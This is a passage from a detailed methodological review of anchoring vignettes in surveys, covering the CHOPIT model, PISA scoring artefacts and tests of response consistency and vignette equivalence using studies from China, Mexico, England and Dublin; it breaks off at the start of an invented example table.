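All four respondents get the same corrected position, as long as they distort their ratings of the vignettes exactly as they distort their ratings of themselves. The ranking method works for the first three, who all get rank 5. But it gives rank 1 to the respondent who reads the scale backwards, because their self-rating of 1.8 is below both of their vignette ratings. It returns a single rank rather than a range that would alert the researcher to the problem.

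The linear formula is sensitive to small errors. If A had rated the higher vignette 5 instead of 6, A's corrected position would be (6 − 4) / (5 − 4) = 2, which would put A back above B. In the ranking method, the same change would only move A from rank 4 to rank 5, level with B. The linear formula also divides by zero if a respondent gives both vignettes the same rating.

Linear correction of ratings is older than anchoring vignettes. Aldrich and McKelvey, in *A Method of Scaling* (1977), studied voters in the 1968 and 1972 American presidential elections, using the candidates as anchors. Their model assumes each candidate has one true position on an issue, which voters perceive with random error and then distort linearly when they answer the survey. Researchers can estimate each voter's distortion and use it to place voters and candidates on a common scale.

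Real candidates are imperfect anchors because they may present themselves differently to different audiences. Vignettes avoid this problem because the researcher writes them, and they can cover subjects on which no public figure has a known position. King and colleagues also mention later work which found that the candidate method estimated candidates' positions well but pulled its estimates of voters' own positions towards the average, especially for poorly informed voters.

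### Political say in China and Mexico

King and colleagues first tried the ranking method on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. The World Health Organization had surveyed them in 2002 as a pilot for larger national studies. In the raw self-ratings, Chinese respondents reported more say in government than Mexican respondents did. After the correction, the Mexicans ranked higher. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, who can't vote and has given up. (*mexchn*, the public version of the data, lists only 371 Chinese respondents with valid answers. It leaves out people whose age, sex or education is missing.)

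King and colleagues had no independent measurement of political efficacy to check this against, so they inferred the right answer from political facts. Mexican voters had recently voted out the ruling party, the PRI, in an election that international observers widely considered free and fair, and nothing comparable had happened in China.

That is a good reason to believe the direction of the corrected gap, but it can't show whether the size is right. Any method that lowered the Chinese ratings enough would have passed the same test. The test also concerns national averages, so it can't show whether the method ranked individuals correctly within either country.

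### Estimating thresholds with CHOPIT

The ranking method requires each respondent to rate every vignette, which makes surveys long. King and colleagues therefore developed the compound hierarchical ordered probit (CHOPIT), a three-part model that estimates thresholds from respondents' characteristics.

The part for self-ratings starts from the respondent's actual level μᵢ, which depends on characteristics *x*ᵢ such as country, age, sex and education. Respondents perceive their own level with some error and then choose an answer:

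μᵢ = β*x*ᵢ

perceived own level = μᵢ + εᵢ, with εᵢ ~ N(0, 1)

answer = *k* if the perceived level lies between τᵢ₍ₖ₋₁₎ and τᵢₖ.

N(0, 1) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If several questions measure the same concept, the model adds a random term to μᵢ for individual differences that the characteristics don't explain.

The part for vignettes has the same form, but the level no longer depends on the respondent:

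perceived level of vignette *j* = θⱼ + *u*ᵢⱼ, with *u*ᵢⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

answer = *k* if the perceived level lies between τᵢ₍ₖ₋₁₎ and τᵢₖ.

The remaining part describes how the thresholds depend on characteristics *v*ᵢ, which may be the same as *x*ᵢ:

τᵢ₁ = γ₁*v*ᵢ

τᵢₖ = τᵢ₍ₖ₋₁₎ + exp(γₖ*v*ᵢ) for every later threshold.

γ₁ moves all the thresholds up or down together, while the later γs change the widths of the answer categories. The exponential function is always positive, so the thresholds stay in order.

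Self-ratings alone can identify only the difference between a group's effect on thresholds and its effect on latent positions. Vignettes make it possible to separate the two effects. Under vignette equivalence, θⱼ is the same for all respondents, so any systematic difference between groups in the vignette ratings must come from the thresholds. The vignette ratings therefore identify the γs. Under response consistency, the same γs apply to the self-ratings, which then identify β.

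This is also why only a subsample has to rate the vignettes. Once the model has estimated how thresholds vary with characteristics, it can apply the result to people with the same characteristics who never saw a vignette. For example, a researcher could write four vignettes and show each to a different quarter of the sample, so that every respondent answers only one extra question.

### What the model found

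King and colleagues reanalysed the Chinese and Mexican data with CHOPIT and with an ordered probit, a similar model that gives everyone the same thresholds. Both models took account of age, sex and education. Their estimates are in standard deviations of the error in people's perception of their own level.

| Effect of being Chinese rather than Mexican | Ordered probit | CHOPIT |
|---|---|---|
| On the latent position | +0.67 | −0.36 |
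| On the first threshold | fixed at 0 | −1.06 |

The CHOPIT estimates nearly reproduce the ordinary model's misleading result. Chinese respondents' latent position is 0.36 units lower, but their threshold is 1.06 units lower, so they seem 0.70 units higher, close to the 0.67 in the table. The match isn't exact because the other thresholds shifted by different amounts. The coefficients imply that the "little say" category was about 15% narrower for Chinese respondents than for comparable Mexicans, while "some say" was 41% wider and "a lot of say" 88% wider. Subtracting a constant from the Chinese ratings would not have corrected for these differences.

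The estimated vignette levels were in the intended order, from 1.28 for Alison to 0.62 for Moses, although the model did not impose that order. King and colleagues take this as some evidence that respondents understood the vignettes as intended.

But the vignettes were close together compared with the error in people's perceptions of them, which had a standard deviation of 0.79. Under the model's assumptions, the error in a comparison of two vignettes has a standard deviation of about 1.11, so roughly 28% of respondents would perceive Moses as having more say than Alison. CHOPIT can average out these errors over hundreds of people, but they would make the linear formula very unreliable for any one respondent.

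A second application allowed a check against a physical measurement. Surveys in China (9,484 people) and Slovakia (1,183) asked how much difficulty respondents had recognising someone across the road. Random halves of the respondents rated eight vignettes about eyesight and took an eye chart test. The test result is the distance at which someone with normal vision sees as well as the respondent does at 6 metres, so a higher number means worse sight. It averaged 10.8 metres in China and 8.0 in Slovakia.

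An ordinary ordered probit on the self-ratings showed almost no difference between the countries (0.01 units). CHOPIT estimated that Chinese respondents' sight was worse by 0.46 units, which agrees with the chart. This is stronger evidence than the political example because King and colleagues measured the right answer instead of inferring it. But the chart and the model use different units, so the test confirms only the direction of one difference between two countries. Eyesight is also much more concrete than a value.

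### What the model demands

CHOPIT corrects only the differences in scale use that the characteristics in *v*ᵢ can predict. If *v*ᵢ contains only nationality, the model gives every Mexican the same thresholds, so a Mexican who rates cautiously will still appear to have less say than one who rates boldly, even if both have equal say. The ranking method doesn't have this limitation because it takes each respondent's scale use from their own vignette ratings.

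King and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing characteristics. Among people with identical *v*ᵢ, self-ratings and vignette ratings should be unrelated. If people who rate themselves high also rate the vignettes high, they probably share some habit of scale use that the model doesn't include. Later versions, including the one that Huang and colleagues use, add a random individual term to the thresholds to capture such habits. King and colleagues left this term out partly because it would rule out collecting self-ratings and vignette ratings from separate samples.

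The model must also include the characteristics that determine respondents' actual levels. As in any regression, if Chinese and Mexican respondents differ in some omitted characteristic that affects how much political say they have, the estimated effect of nationality includes that characteristic's effect.

The model also assumes that errors are normally distributed and that all respondents perceive a given vignette with equal precision. Huang and colleagues doubt that precision is equal. They argue that an older person with failing eyesight can judge a character who needs a magnifying glass more precisely than a 20-year-old with perfect sight can. In their extended model, the error grows with the distance between the respondent's own level and the vignette's, and they report evidence for this pattern in vision data from a World Health Organization study of ageing. The extended model still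 assumes that the average perception of a vignette is the same for everyone, so it relaxes only part of vignette equivalence.

King and colleagues tested their estimation procedure on 1,000 simulated datasets and recovered the true values almost without bias. They generated the data from CHOPIT itself, so the simulations show that the procedure works when the model's assumptions hold. It takes separate tests to find out whether people meet those assumptions. The procedure searches for the parameter values that best fit the answers, and nobody has proved that the search can't stop at values that are only locally best. Wand and colleagues therefore recommend checking the result with a second search method.

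### Choosing the vignettes

A vignette is useful only if respondents differ in how they compare with it. *Anchoring Vignettes* gives the example of a person who can run 500 miles in a day, which fails because every respondent is less mobile than that. The best vignettes are spread evenly across the range of respondents' own levels. When comparing two groups with CHOPIT, the ideal vignette lies between the groups' thresholds, where one group will choose a higher category for it than the other. King's team usually used five to seven vignettes for international surveys and sometimes as many as twelve, though the guide suggests that far fewer may be enough within a single culture.

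King and Wand (2006), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes. One of them uses entropy, a measure of how evenly respondents are spread across the corrected ranks. If *p*ₖ is the proportion of respondents at rank *k*, then

entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

Entropy is 0 when everyone has the same rank and reaches its maximum, ln(2*J* + 1), when all ranks are equally common. Because tied and misordered vignettes produce ranges of ranks instead of single ranks, the method first assigns each of these respondents a rank within their range so that respondents bunch together as much as possible. This gives the minimum entropy, which is high only if the set of vignettes would separate respondents even in this worst case.

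Wand and colleagues applied this to 3,500 people's ratings of how free they were to criticise their government. Four of the characters were Kay, who often publishes criticism in newspapers and sees little risk in it; Michael, who speaks openly although he knows criticism is frowned upon; Bob, who writes to newspapers without using his real name; and Sonny, who is afraid to mention the government even at home.

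| Vignettes | Minimum entropy | Respondents with a range instead of one rank |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1.04 | 0 |
| Kay, Michael | 0.92 | 684 |
| Kay, Michael, Bob | 1.52 | 774 |
| Kay, Bob, Sonny | 1.85 | 532 |
| Kay, Michael, Bob, Sonny | 1.90 | 1,013 |

Kay and Michael together separate respondents less well than Bob alone. The researchers intended Kay to be the freer of the two, but 24% of respondents rated Kay freer, 32% rated Michael freer and 44% gave both the same rating. Adding Michael to the other three vignettes barely raises the entropy but nearly doubles the number of ranges.

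People ordered the survey's six vignettes in 615 different ways. The most common ordering, at 7%, gave every character the same rating. Only 773 people used at least two ratings and never contradicted the intended order. That number rises to 1,246 if the researcher swaps Kay with Michael, and two other characters with each other, to match the order that most respondents preferred. Wand and colleagues allow such changes as long as the same order applies to everyone. But a researcher who takes the order from the data can't use agreement with it as independent evidence that people understood the vignettes.

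Entropy has a similar limitation. If respondents interpret a single vignette in many ways, their answers could spread widely across the ranks, and without a second vignette, no ties or reversals would reveal the problem. Entropy therefore helps researchers compare vignettes that respondents understand in the same way, but it can't establish that they do.

### Does a more reliable score mean a better one?

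The largest dispute about vignettes concerns PISA, the international study of school students' performance. Its 2012 questionnaire included one set of vignettes about how teachers manage their classes and another about how they support students. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes the three teachers in the second set. The most supportive teacher gives mathematics homework every other day and always returns the answers before examinations. The next gives it once a week and also returns the answers in time. The least supportive gives it once a week and never returns the answers in time. Students rated how far they agreed that each teacher was concerned about students' learning. With three vignettes, the ranking method turns each of a student's other answers into one of seven ranks.

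Researchers have often judged such corrections by whether they make answers to related questions agree more closely, make scores more comparable between countries, or make scores correlate better with an outside criterion. For example, *Effects of Anchoring Vignettes on Comparability and Predictive Validity of Student Self-Reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) examined comparability and prediction in PISA data from 64 cultures. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* (Weiss and Roberts, 2018) reviews earlier work and counts PISA among the successes, citing a finding that vignettes improved measurement invariance there.

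von Davier, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Vignette Scoring on Reliability and Validity of Self-Reports*, challenged this kind of evidence. They showed that vignette scoring can increase reliability and correlations even when the original answers are random numbers unrelated to anything else.

Suppose students answer several questions and rate one vignette, all at random on a four-point scale. Their raw answers are uncorrelated. The researcher then replaces each answer with rank 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether it lies below, at or above the student's vignette rating. Students who rated the vignette low tend to get high ranks across the questions, and students who rated it high tend to get low ranks. This raises the correlation between any two answers from 0 to 0.42, and Cronbach's alpha for a four-question scale from 0 to 0.74. Many researchers would accept a scale with that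 alpha as reliable, although the answers contain no information about the students.

Real answers aren't random, but the same mechanism can operate alongside a genuine correction. Suppose that a student's answers all contain the trait *t* and the effect of scale use *d*, plus separate errors for each question. The vignette rating contains *d* and an error *u* of its own. If the trait and scale use are unrelated, the variance that the answers share is

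before subtracting the vignette rating: variance of *t* + variance of *d*

after subtracting it: variance of *t* + variance of *u*.

The correction removes *d* but adds the same *u* to all of a person's answers. Reliability then rises only if the vignette error (*u*) varies more across people than the scale use (*d*) that the correction removes. A nearly perfect correction would lower reliability, because a person's scale use also makes their answers agree with one another. The exception is when people with high levels of the trait tend to give low ratings. Scale use then hides part of the trait, so removing it can legitimately raise reliability.

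This also makes other evidence for vignettes harder to interpret. Weiss and Roberts wrote three vignettes for each of five personality traits and tested them on 423 young people in Rwanda and 143 in the Philippines. The corrected scores were more reliable, which they considered an improvement. They had also predicted that the corrected scores would correlate more strongly with life satisfaction and with counterproductive behaviour at work, but the correlations with life satisfaction hardly changed and those with counterproductive behaviour weakened. Error added by the vignettes would make scores more reliable without improving prediction, although a correction that removed shared scale use from both measures could also weaken their correlation.

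Higher correlations with achievement wouldn't show that the correction worked either. Rating a vignette requires reading and comparing descriptions, and *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* discusses how cognitive ability may therefore affect answers to a questionnaire about something else. If stronger readers rate the unsupportive teacher lower because they notice the missing answers, their own teachers will rank higher by comparison. The corrected scores would then correlate with test results even if strong and weak readers had equally supportive teachers and used the scale in the same way.

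A stricter check would correct each student's answers with the vignette ratings of another, randomly chosen student. Those ratings vary just as much but contain no information about how the first student uses the scale. If reliability rose as much as with the student's own ratings, the increase would be an artefact. Random errors in vignette ratings matter less for national averages because they largely cancel out, but a difference between countries in how well students understand the vignettes would remain however many students took part.

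## Do people rate themselves and a vignette on the same scale?

The vignette correction depends on response consistency, but for ordinary reasons people might judge themselves by different thresholds than they use for others.

### Motives and double standards

People who are out of work before retirement age may feel pressure to explain why, and some receive benefits that depend on poor health. Both give them a reason to overstate their own health problems, but not those of the person in a vignette. Bago d'Uva and colleagues call this overstatement "justification bias" and note that it has long distorted estimates of how health affects employment among older people.

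Suppose that Carol and Dan are both 60 and have equally good memories. Both say that a forgetful character in a vignette has "mild" difficulty. Carol, who has a job, also reports mild difficulty for herself, while Dan, who has no job, reports moderate difficulty. Because their vignette ratings agree, the correction detects no difference in thresholds and leaves the gap between their self-ratings unchanged. The corrected data therefore still wrongly show that Dan has a worse memory than Carol.

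If losing his job had changed what Dan means by "moderate difficulty" in general, he would judge the character more severely too, and the correction would work. Vignettes can remove only the part of a bias that also affects how people rate others.

People can apply double standards without having a motive to. *Validating the Use of Vignettes for Subjective Threshold Scales* (Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues, 2007) found that students at an Irish university judged the same amount of drinking to be more excessive when the character had a woman's name. If people's standards depend on who the character is, they may judge themselves by a different standard too. Survey designers try to prevent this by matching the characters' age and sex to the respondent's, but *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) reports that this sometimes seems ineffective.

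Au and Lorgelly (2014), in *Anchoring vignettes for health comparisons*, interviewed people who had just rated themselves and several vignettes on a standard health questionnaire. They concluded that consistency may not hold for some respondents. Consistency was more likely when respondents put themselves in the character's place, but the guide on King's website advises against asking them to do that.

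### Recovering thresholds without vignettes

To test response consistency, researchers need a second estimate of the thresholds people use for themselves, which objective measures can provide. Suppose everyone in a survey has taken memory tests. If people who are out of work report more difficulty with memory than working people with the same scores, and the tests capture everything relevant about memory, the two groups must be using different thresholds.

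Let *x* be 1 for people out of work and 0 for everyone else. A respondent then answers above category *k* when

g(test scores) + individual variation > baseline thresholdₖ + γₖ*x*.

The function g turns test scores into a latent position and is the same for everyone. Group membership no longer appears on the left-hand side, so the self-ratings identify γₖ, the effect of being out of work on each threshold. The vignette ratings give a separate estimate, γᵛₖ. The strict test of response consistency is whether γₖ = γᵛₖ for every threshold and every characteristic in the model.

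This test requires objective measures that are free of differences in scale use and capture every difference in latent position between the groups. If people out of work have slightly worse memories in some way that the measures don't capture, this will wrongly appear in the model as a difference in thresholds. The strict test also assumes vignette equivalence, because the vignettes can't be used to estimate thresholds if the groups perceive the characters differently.

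Bago d'Uva and colleagues therefore added a weaker test. Let δ be the group difference in memory that the tests miss, and δᵛ the group difference in how respondents perceive the vignettes. The model then estimates γₖ − δ from the self-ratings and γᵛₖ − δᵛ from the vignettes, and these can differ even if people are perfectly consistent. But δ disappears from the distance between two thresholds:

(γ₂ − δ) − (γ₁ − δ) = γ₂ − γ₁.

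In the same way, δᵛ disappears from the distances between the vignette thresholds. The weaker test checks only whether the two sets of distances agree. It is still valid when the objective measures are incomplete or vignette equivalence fails, as long as δ and δᵛ are the same at every level of health.

However, the weaker test can't detect a uniform shift. If Dan moves all his thresholds by the same amount when he rates himself, the distances between them stay the same, and he passes. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence against response consistency, but passing it is only weak evidence in favour.

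### Memory and mobility in England

Bago d'Uva and colleagues applied both tests to the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, using interviews from 2006–07. Respondents rated how much difficulty they had had in the last 30 days with "concentrating or remembering things" and with moving around. They then rated three characters in each domain, imagining that each character shared their age and background. For example, Mary loses her keys or glasses once a week but finds them within five minutes. Eve can't concentrate for more than 15 minutes and never finishes a task. Few people reported severe or extreme difficulty, so the researchers merged these answers with "moderate", leaving three categories and two thresholds.

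The cognition analysis covered memory and concentration, using nine tests and 1,782 respondents aged 50 and over. The tests included recalling ten words after a delay, naming as many animals as possible in a minute, and remembering to initial a page without being reminded. The mobility analysis used 1,280 respondents, all at least 60, because only that age group took the walking test, in which an interviewer timed them over eight feet. The other mobility measures were answers to specific questions, such as whether respondents had difficulty walking 100 yards or picking up a small coin.

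The study also tested a consequence of vignette equivalence. If everyone perceives the same level in each vignette, everyone must perceive the same difference between any two of them. In the model for this test, the perceived level of vignette *j* is

θⱼ + λⱼ*x* + random error,

with λ set to zero for one vignette that serves as the reference. Equivalence requires every other λ to be zero too. This test needs no objective measures, but it misses any misperception that affects all the vignettes equally.

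For each test, the table gives a statistic that measures how much worse the model fits when it has to satisfy the assumption. If the assumption were true, the statistic would on average be close to its degrees of freedom, which are in brackets.

| Assumption | Cognition | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Same thresholds for self and vignettes (strict) | 43.26 (21), p = 0.003 | 55.18 (19), p < 0.001 |
| Same distances between thresholds (weaker) | 13.10 (11), p = 0.287 | 20.35 (10), p = 0.026 |
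| Same perceived differences between vignettes | 105.56 (20), p < 0.001 | 44.66 (18), p = 0.001 |

For mobility, all three assumptions fail. For cognition, the strict and weaker tests disagree. People may shift both thresholds equally when they rate themselves, which only the strict test can detect. Or they may rate themselves and the vignettes on the same scale, and the strict test fails because groups perceive the vignettes differently or because the memory tests are incomplete. The second explanation is plausible because equivalence clearly fails, but the method still doesn't work, since it needs both consistency and equivalence.

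These figures are the same in the 2009 working paper and the 2011 journal version, but the versions differ elsewhere. In the working paper, a table that tests for differences in thresholds has two column headings swapped, so it seems to show that people out of work differ in how they rate the vignettes rather than themselves. The journal version corrects this, but its conclusion mistakenly names age as the one characteristic that passes every test for cognition, when its results show that it was gender. The journal version is also more pessimistic about the method, expressing "serious doubt" where the working paper had "some doubt". One reason may be that it adds a comparison with the objective measures, discussed below.

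If ties count as correct, 93.4% of people put the cognition vignettes in the intended order, and 94.5% did so for mobility. But people who agreed on the order didn't necessarily agree on the distances between vignettes. According to estimates in the working paper, people with A-levels or higher qualifications perceived a wider gap between Mary and Eve than people with no qualifications did, by 0.65 standard deviations of the random error in vignette perceptions. This result could also mean that people used different thresholds for different characters. CHOPIT assumes that neither happens.

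### Did people out of work overstate their problems?

For cognition, the results fit the theory of justification bias. People under 65 without a job reported more difficulty than other people with the same test scores. Their two thresholds for rating themselves were 0.40 and 0.32 units higher, meaning that they needed a better memory to avoid reporting a given degree of difficulty. Their thresholds for rating the vignettes differed from other people's by only −0.06 and 0.10, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The strict test rejected consistency for employment (p = 0.012).

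The weaker test did not (p = 0.248), but it had little chance of doing so, because it can't detect a uniform shift and the two shifts, 0.40 and 0.32, are nearly equal. The main alternative explanation is that people out of work really have worse memories in ways the nine tests missed. Bago d'Uva and colleagues think this is unlikely because the tests cover so many abilities, but they can't rule it out.

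For mobility, there was no sign of justification bias, but this is weak evidence that there was none. Only about 200 people in the sample were under 65 and out of work, so the estimates are imprecise. Apart from the walking test, the "objective" measures were self-reported. Bago d'Uva and colleagues argue, reasonably, that questions about specific tasks leave little room for differences in thresholds. But someone with a motive to exaggerate could also claim to have trouble with stairs. The exaggeration would then count as real immobility in the model, and the results would not show the bias.

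The largest conflict between the two sets of thresholds concerned ethnicity. Compared with respondents from ethnic minorities, white respondents seemed optimistic about their own mobility and pessimistic about the characters'. However, about 99% of each sample was white, so these estimates depend on roughly 20 minority respondents for cognition and 15 for mobility. The overall rejections don't depend on the ethnicity estimates, because subtracting the statistic for ethnicity from the strict test's total leaves 31.8 on 19 degrees of freedom for cognition and 35.0 on 17 for mobility, both significant at the 5% level.

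### Students' drinking

Van Soest and colleagues studied drinking, which is much easier to measure. In 2006, about 3,500 students at University College Dublin completed their online survey. Students described their own drinking over the past year as mild, moderate, some cause for concern, excessive or extreme. They used the same words for characters who had a stated number of drinks on a night out. The students also reported how many drinks they had on a typical day when they drank.

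This allows a direct comparison between students' ratings of themselves and of a character who drinks about as much as they do. The table shows the percentage who chose "some cause for concern" or worse.

| Student's usual number of drinks | Own drinking | Similar character, rated by these students | Same character, rated by all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5–6 | 26.2 | 16.3 | 23.9 |
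| 7–9 | 52.5 | 58.2 | 75.8 |
| 10 or more | 77.7 | 73.0 | 92.4 |

The heavier drinkers were almost as lenient towards characters who drank like them as they were towards themselves, as response consistency predicts. A student who made excuses only for their own drinking would have judged those characters as harshly as everyone else did.

The match is poorer among students who drank less. Those who usually had five or six drinks were more likely to call their own drinking a concern than the character's, but also more likely to call their own mild (18.7% against 7.8% for the character's). This is probably because the vignettes leave out how often the character drinks, while the students knew how often they drank themselves. Some had five drinks several times a week and others once a month.

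Van Soest and colleagues then compared statistical models of all the answers. The models fit much better when thresholds could differ between students. Correcting for these differences with the vignettes also brought the ratings closer to the reported number of drinks. The correlation between the two rose from 0.92 to 0.96 for the levels that the model predicted from students' characteristics, and from 0.64 to 0.74 with individual variation included.

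The correction made one of its clearest improvements for students from abroad. They drank much less than Irish students, by 0.84 units on the model's scale, but the difference in uncorrected self-ratings was only 0.22 because they had stricter standards. The correction increased that difference to 0.57. Women drank less than men by 0.50 units, but the correction only increased the difference in their self-ratings from 0.27 to 0.30.

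Students reported the number of drinks themselves, although the survey was confidential. Those who wanted to look moderate could have understated the number and also described their drinking mildly, so that the two answers agreed. The study is therefore stronger evidence for response consistency when people simply have different standards than when they misreport to look better.

### Rating a description of oneself

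A third way to test consistency is to write a vignette about the respondent. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues (2011) did this in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, using an internet panel of American adults. Voňková's doctoral thesis, *The Use of Subjective Survey Data* (2011), includes the experiment and describes its design in detail.

In December 2008, panel members rated their own health in several domains and answered more specific questions about it. For sleep, these questions covered falling asleep, waking during the night and feeling rested in the morning. The researchers turned each person's answers into a description of a hypothetical person. In March 2009, the same respondents rated this description and two others that didn't match their own health, in random order. The three-month gap and the extra vignettes made it less likely that people would recognise themselves.

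If respondents are consistent, the vignette rating should differ only by chance from the self-rating they gave in December. A change in health between the interviews doesn't affect the test, because both ratings concern the respondent's health in December. But the test does assume that respondents' thresholds stayed the same for three months and that the vignette left out nothing important.

The two sets of ratings looked similar in several of the study's five domains, but only sleep passed the formal tests. For mobility, concentration, breathing and mood, Kapteyn and colleagues had to reject either response consistency or the extra assumptions, and further analysis suggested that the extra assumptions were the bigger problem. For example, the mobility description came from two questions, about walking and climbing stairs, but a person with a painful hip knows much more about how well they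 move around.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant et al., 2015) also reports encouraging evidence on response consistency for some of the world's most widely used health vignettes.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from using different statistical criteria. Van Soest and colleagues preferred a model with response consistency because it scored best on Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for every parameter. Bago d'Uva and colleagues used likelihood ratio tests, which are stricter in models with many parameters.

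Each study's criterion can be applied to the other study's published figures. In the Irish data, giving students separate thresholds for themselves and the characters adds 72 parameters and improves the likelihood ratio statistic by 109.2, which is significant (p ≈ 0.003). A likelihood ratio test would therefore reject consistency here too, if the number of drinks measured everything students had in mind when they rated their drinking. Akaike's criterion requires an improvement of two per parameter, or 144, so it favours consistency.

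In the English data, Akaike's criterion would require an improvement of 42 for cognition, where the actual improvement was 43.26, and 38 for mobility, where it was 55.18. Cognition is therefore close to a tie, but consistency still clearly fails for mobility, so the choice of criterion explains only some of the difference.

Whether people use the same scale also depends on the topic. A vignette can describe one night's drinking almost completely by giving the number of drinks, but no short description can fully capture a person's memory, so respondents fill the gaps in their own ways. Bago d'Uva and colleagues blame phrases such as "often makes mistakes" and "some light household work", which are as open to interpretation as the answer categories they are meant to correct. They recommend describing specific activities and how often problems occur, but acknowledge that this is harder for mental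 health or life satisfaction than for physical health.

Even within one topic, the result of the correction can depend on the vignette. Voňková compared self-ratings of memory and concentration with several tests in a survey of older Europeans. Before correction, the levels predicted from the self-ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with those predicted from a numeracy test. Correcting with one vignette at a time changed it to 0.54, 0.72 or 0.78. For a test of verbal fluency, the same three vignettes raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.73 and 0.74. A researcher with one vignette and one test could have concluded either that the correction makes self-ratings agree much better with the test or that it makes them agree less.

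### Can a correction help if its assumptions are false?

A significant test result shows that an assumption isn't exactly true, but it doesn't show that the correction increases the error. The correction reduces the error whenever scale use shifts the vignette ratings in the same direction as the self-rating and by less than twice as much, so it can help even when response consistency fails by a wide margin.

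The English estimates include evidence both for and against the assumption that people rate themselves and a vignette on the same scale. The table shows how much belonging to a group shifts the threshold between "no difficulty" and "mild difficulty". Positive numbers mean that the group reports difficulty more readily. The last column is the difference between the two shifts. If the estimates based on objective measures are right, this difference is the error left after the correction.

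| Group and domain | Shift for self | Shift for vignettes | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 or over, cognition | +0.42 | +0.36 | +0.06 |
| Under 65 and out of work, cognition | +0.32 | +0.10 | +0.22 |
| Women, mobility | −0.28 | +0.05 | −0.33 |
| A-levels or higher, mobility | +0.06 | +0.34 | −0.28 |

The correction removes most of the error for the oldest respondents, but less than a third of it for people out of work. It makes the error slightly larger for women's mobility and creates an error for educated people's mobility, where there was almost none. These estimates are uncertain, and several of the shifts could be zero.

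Incomplete objective measures could explain some of these failures. If the memory tests miss part of the decline that comes with age, for example, they make old people seem readier to report difficulty than they are. But incomplete measures can't explain why the two methods disagree about gender and mobility. Men had less difficulty moving around than women, but reported more difficulty than women with the same objective results. If better measures revealed a larger male advantage, men would seem even readier to report difficulty, and the vignettes, which suggest the opposite tendency, would be further from the truth.

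The journal version of the English study also tested the correction as a whole. Bago d'Uva and colleagues used self-ratings, with and without the correction, to predict each person's health from characteristics such as age and wealth. They then compared the predictions with an index built from the objective measures. The correction lowered the correlation between the predictions and the index from 0.508 to 0.459 for cognition and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility. The equivalent correlation rose in Dublin.

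The assumption of response consistency also affects comparisons between countries. *External validation of the use of vignettes in cross-country health studies* (Datta Gupta, Kristensen and Pozzoli, 2010) used objective health measures to relax this assumption. The relaxed model fitted the data better than standard CHOPIT and produced a significantly different ranking of the countries' health. A ranking based on vignette-corrected ratings may therefore depend partly on an untested assumption.

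Most of these checks require an objective measure, which values lack. Kapteyn and colleagues' experiment is the exception because it needs only a description of the respondent detailed enough to stand in for them. It may be possible to write such a description of someone's views on tradition or equality.

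## Does everyone see the same level in a vignette?

Even if people use the same thresholds for themselves and for a character in a vignette, the correction goes wrong if they picture the character differently from one another. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues give the example of a character who sees a doctor once a year. Readers in a rich country may take this for a routine check-up and imagine someone who looks after their health. Readers in a poor country may conclude that the character is often ill. The two groups are then rating people with different levels of health, which violates vignette equivalence.

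### How readers come to see different people

A vignette is only a few sentences long, so readers fill in the rest from what they know. Concrete details don't always help. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues list several doubtful ones in the World Health Organization's health vignettes, which nearly 350,000 people in 70 countries have rated. One character has pain from using a computer too much, which may mean something different where few people use them at work. Four vignettes about eyesight mention reading, although literacy varies greatly between countries. Grol-Prokopczyk also considers obesity a risky detail, because it might suggest good health to readers who see it as a sign of having enough to eat and poor health to those who associate it with diabetes. Readers can also misunderstand a grammatically correct translation, as when Vietnamese speakers took "nursing home" to mean a luxurious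 resort.

Readers may also judge a character on different dimensions. If a vignette about life satisfaction describes someone with a good career and few friends, the rating may depend on which the reader cares about more. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) tried to prevent this by telling participants that the character's values might differ from their own and that they should take the character's perspective. But participants then have to guess what the character values, and their guesses may differ from one another.

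A character's age, sex and ethnicity also cause problems, because readers infer them from as little as a first name. In a long-running study in Wisconsin, older adults rated characters' health more harshly than younger adults did. After correcting for this difference, health did not appear to decline with age. Grol-Prokopczyk suspects that older respondents ignored the instruction to imagine someone their own age and judged the characters by the standards they would apply to a younger person.

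### Deaton's objection

The economist Angus Deaton questioned whether vignettes can separate real differences from differences in scale use. He was responding to a study by Arie Kapteyn, James Smith and Arthur van Soest that compared work disability among Americans and Europeans. The two groups gave similar ratings of their own disability, but Americans rated the characters in vignettes as less disabled than Europeans did. Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest concluded that Americans have stricter standards for calling someone disabled, so the same self-rating indicates more disability in the United States.

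Deaton (2011), in *Comment on "Work Disability, Work, and Justification Bias in Europe and the United States"*, offers another explanation. Disability may be equally common in both places, as the self-ratings suggest, and Americans may be harder on other people than on themselves. The data fit both explanations. In his view, the correction replaces the assumption that self-ratings are comparable between countries with the no more plausible assumption that empathy is comparable. Researchers could measure empathy with more vignettes, but those would need vignettes of their own, and so on.

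This is mainly an objection to response consistency, but Deaton also doubts vignette equivalence. Before his hip replacement, even people who tried hard to understand how disabled he was had little idea. Since then, he has had much more sympathy for other people's joint pain. Someone who has had a bad hip may therefore see more disability in a vignette about a bad hip than someone who hasn't.

Deaton's argument is hard to answer without an outside measurement, such as the eye charts in China and Slovakia or the number of drinks in Dublin, so it is especially serious for values.

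### What a test can detect

Researchers can test whether groups agree on the order of the vignettes and on the distances between them. But neither test can detect whether one group sees every vignette as higher or lower by the same amount, because a uniform shift in that group's thresholds would produce the same ratings.

In this invented example, two groups rate their own health and two characters from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Health runs from 0 to 100. Group B rates both characters one point higher than group A does, and there are two possible reasons:

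| | Group A | Group B, if its thresholds are lower | Group B, if it sees healthier characters |
|---|---|---|---|
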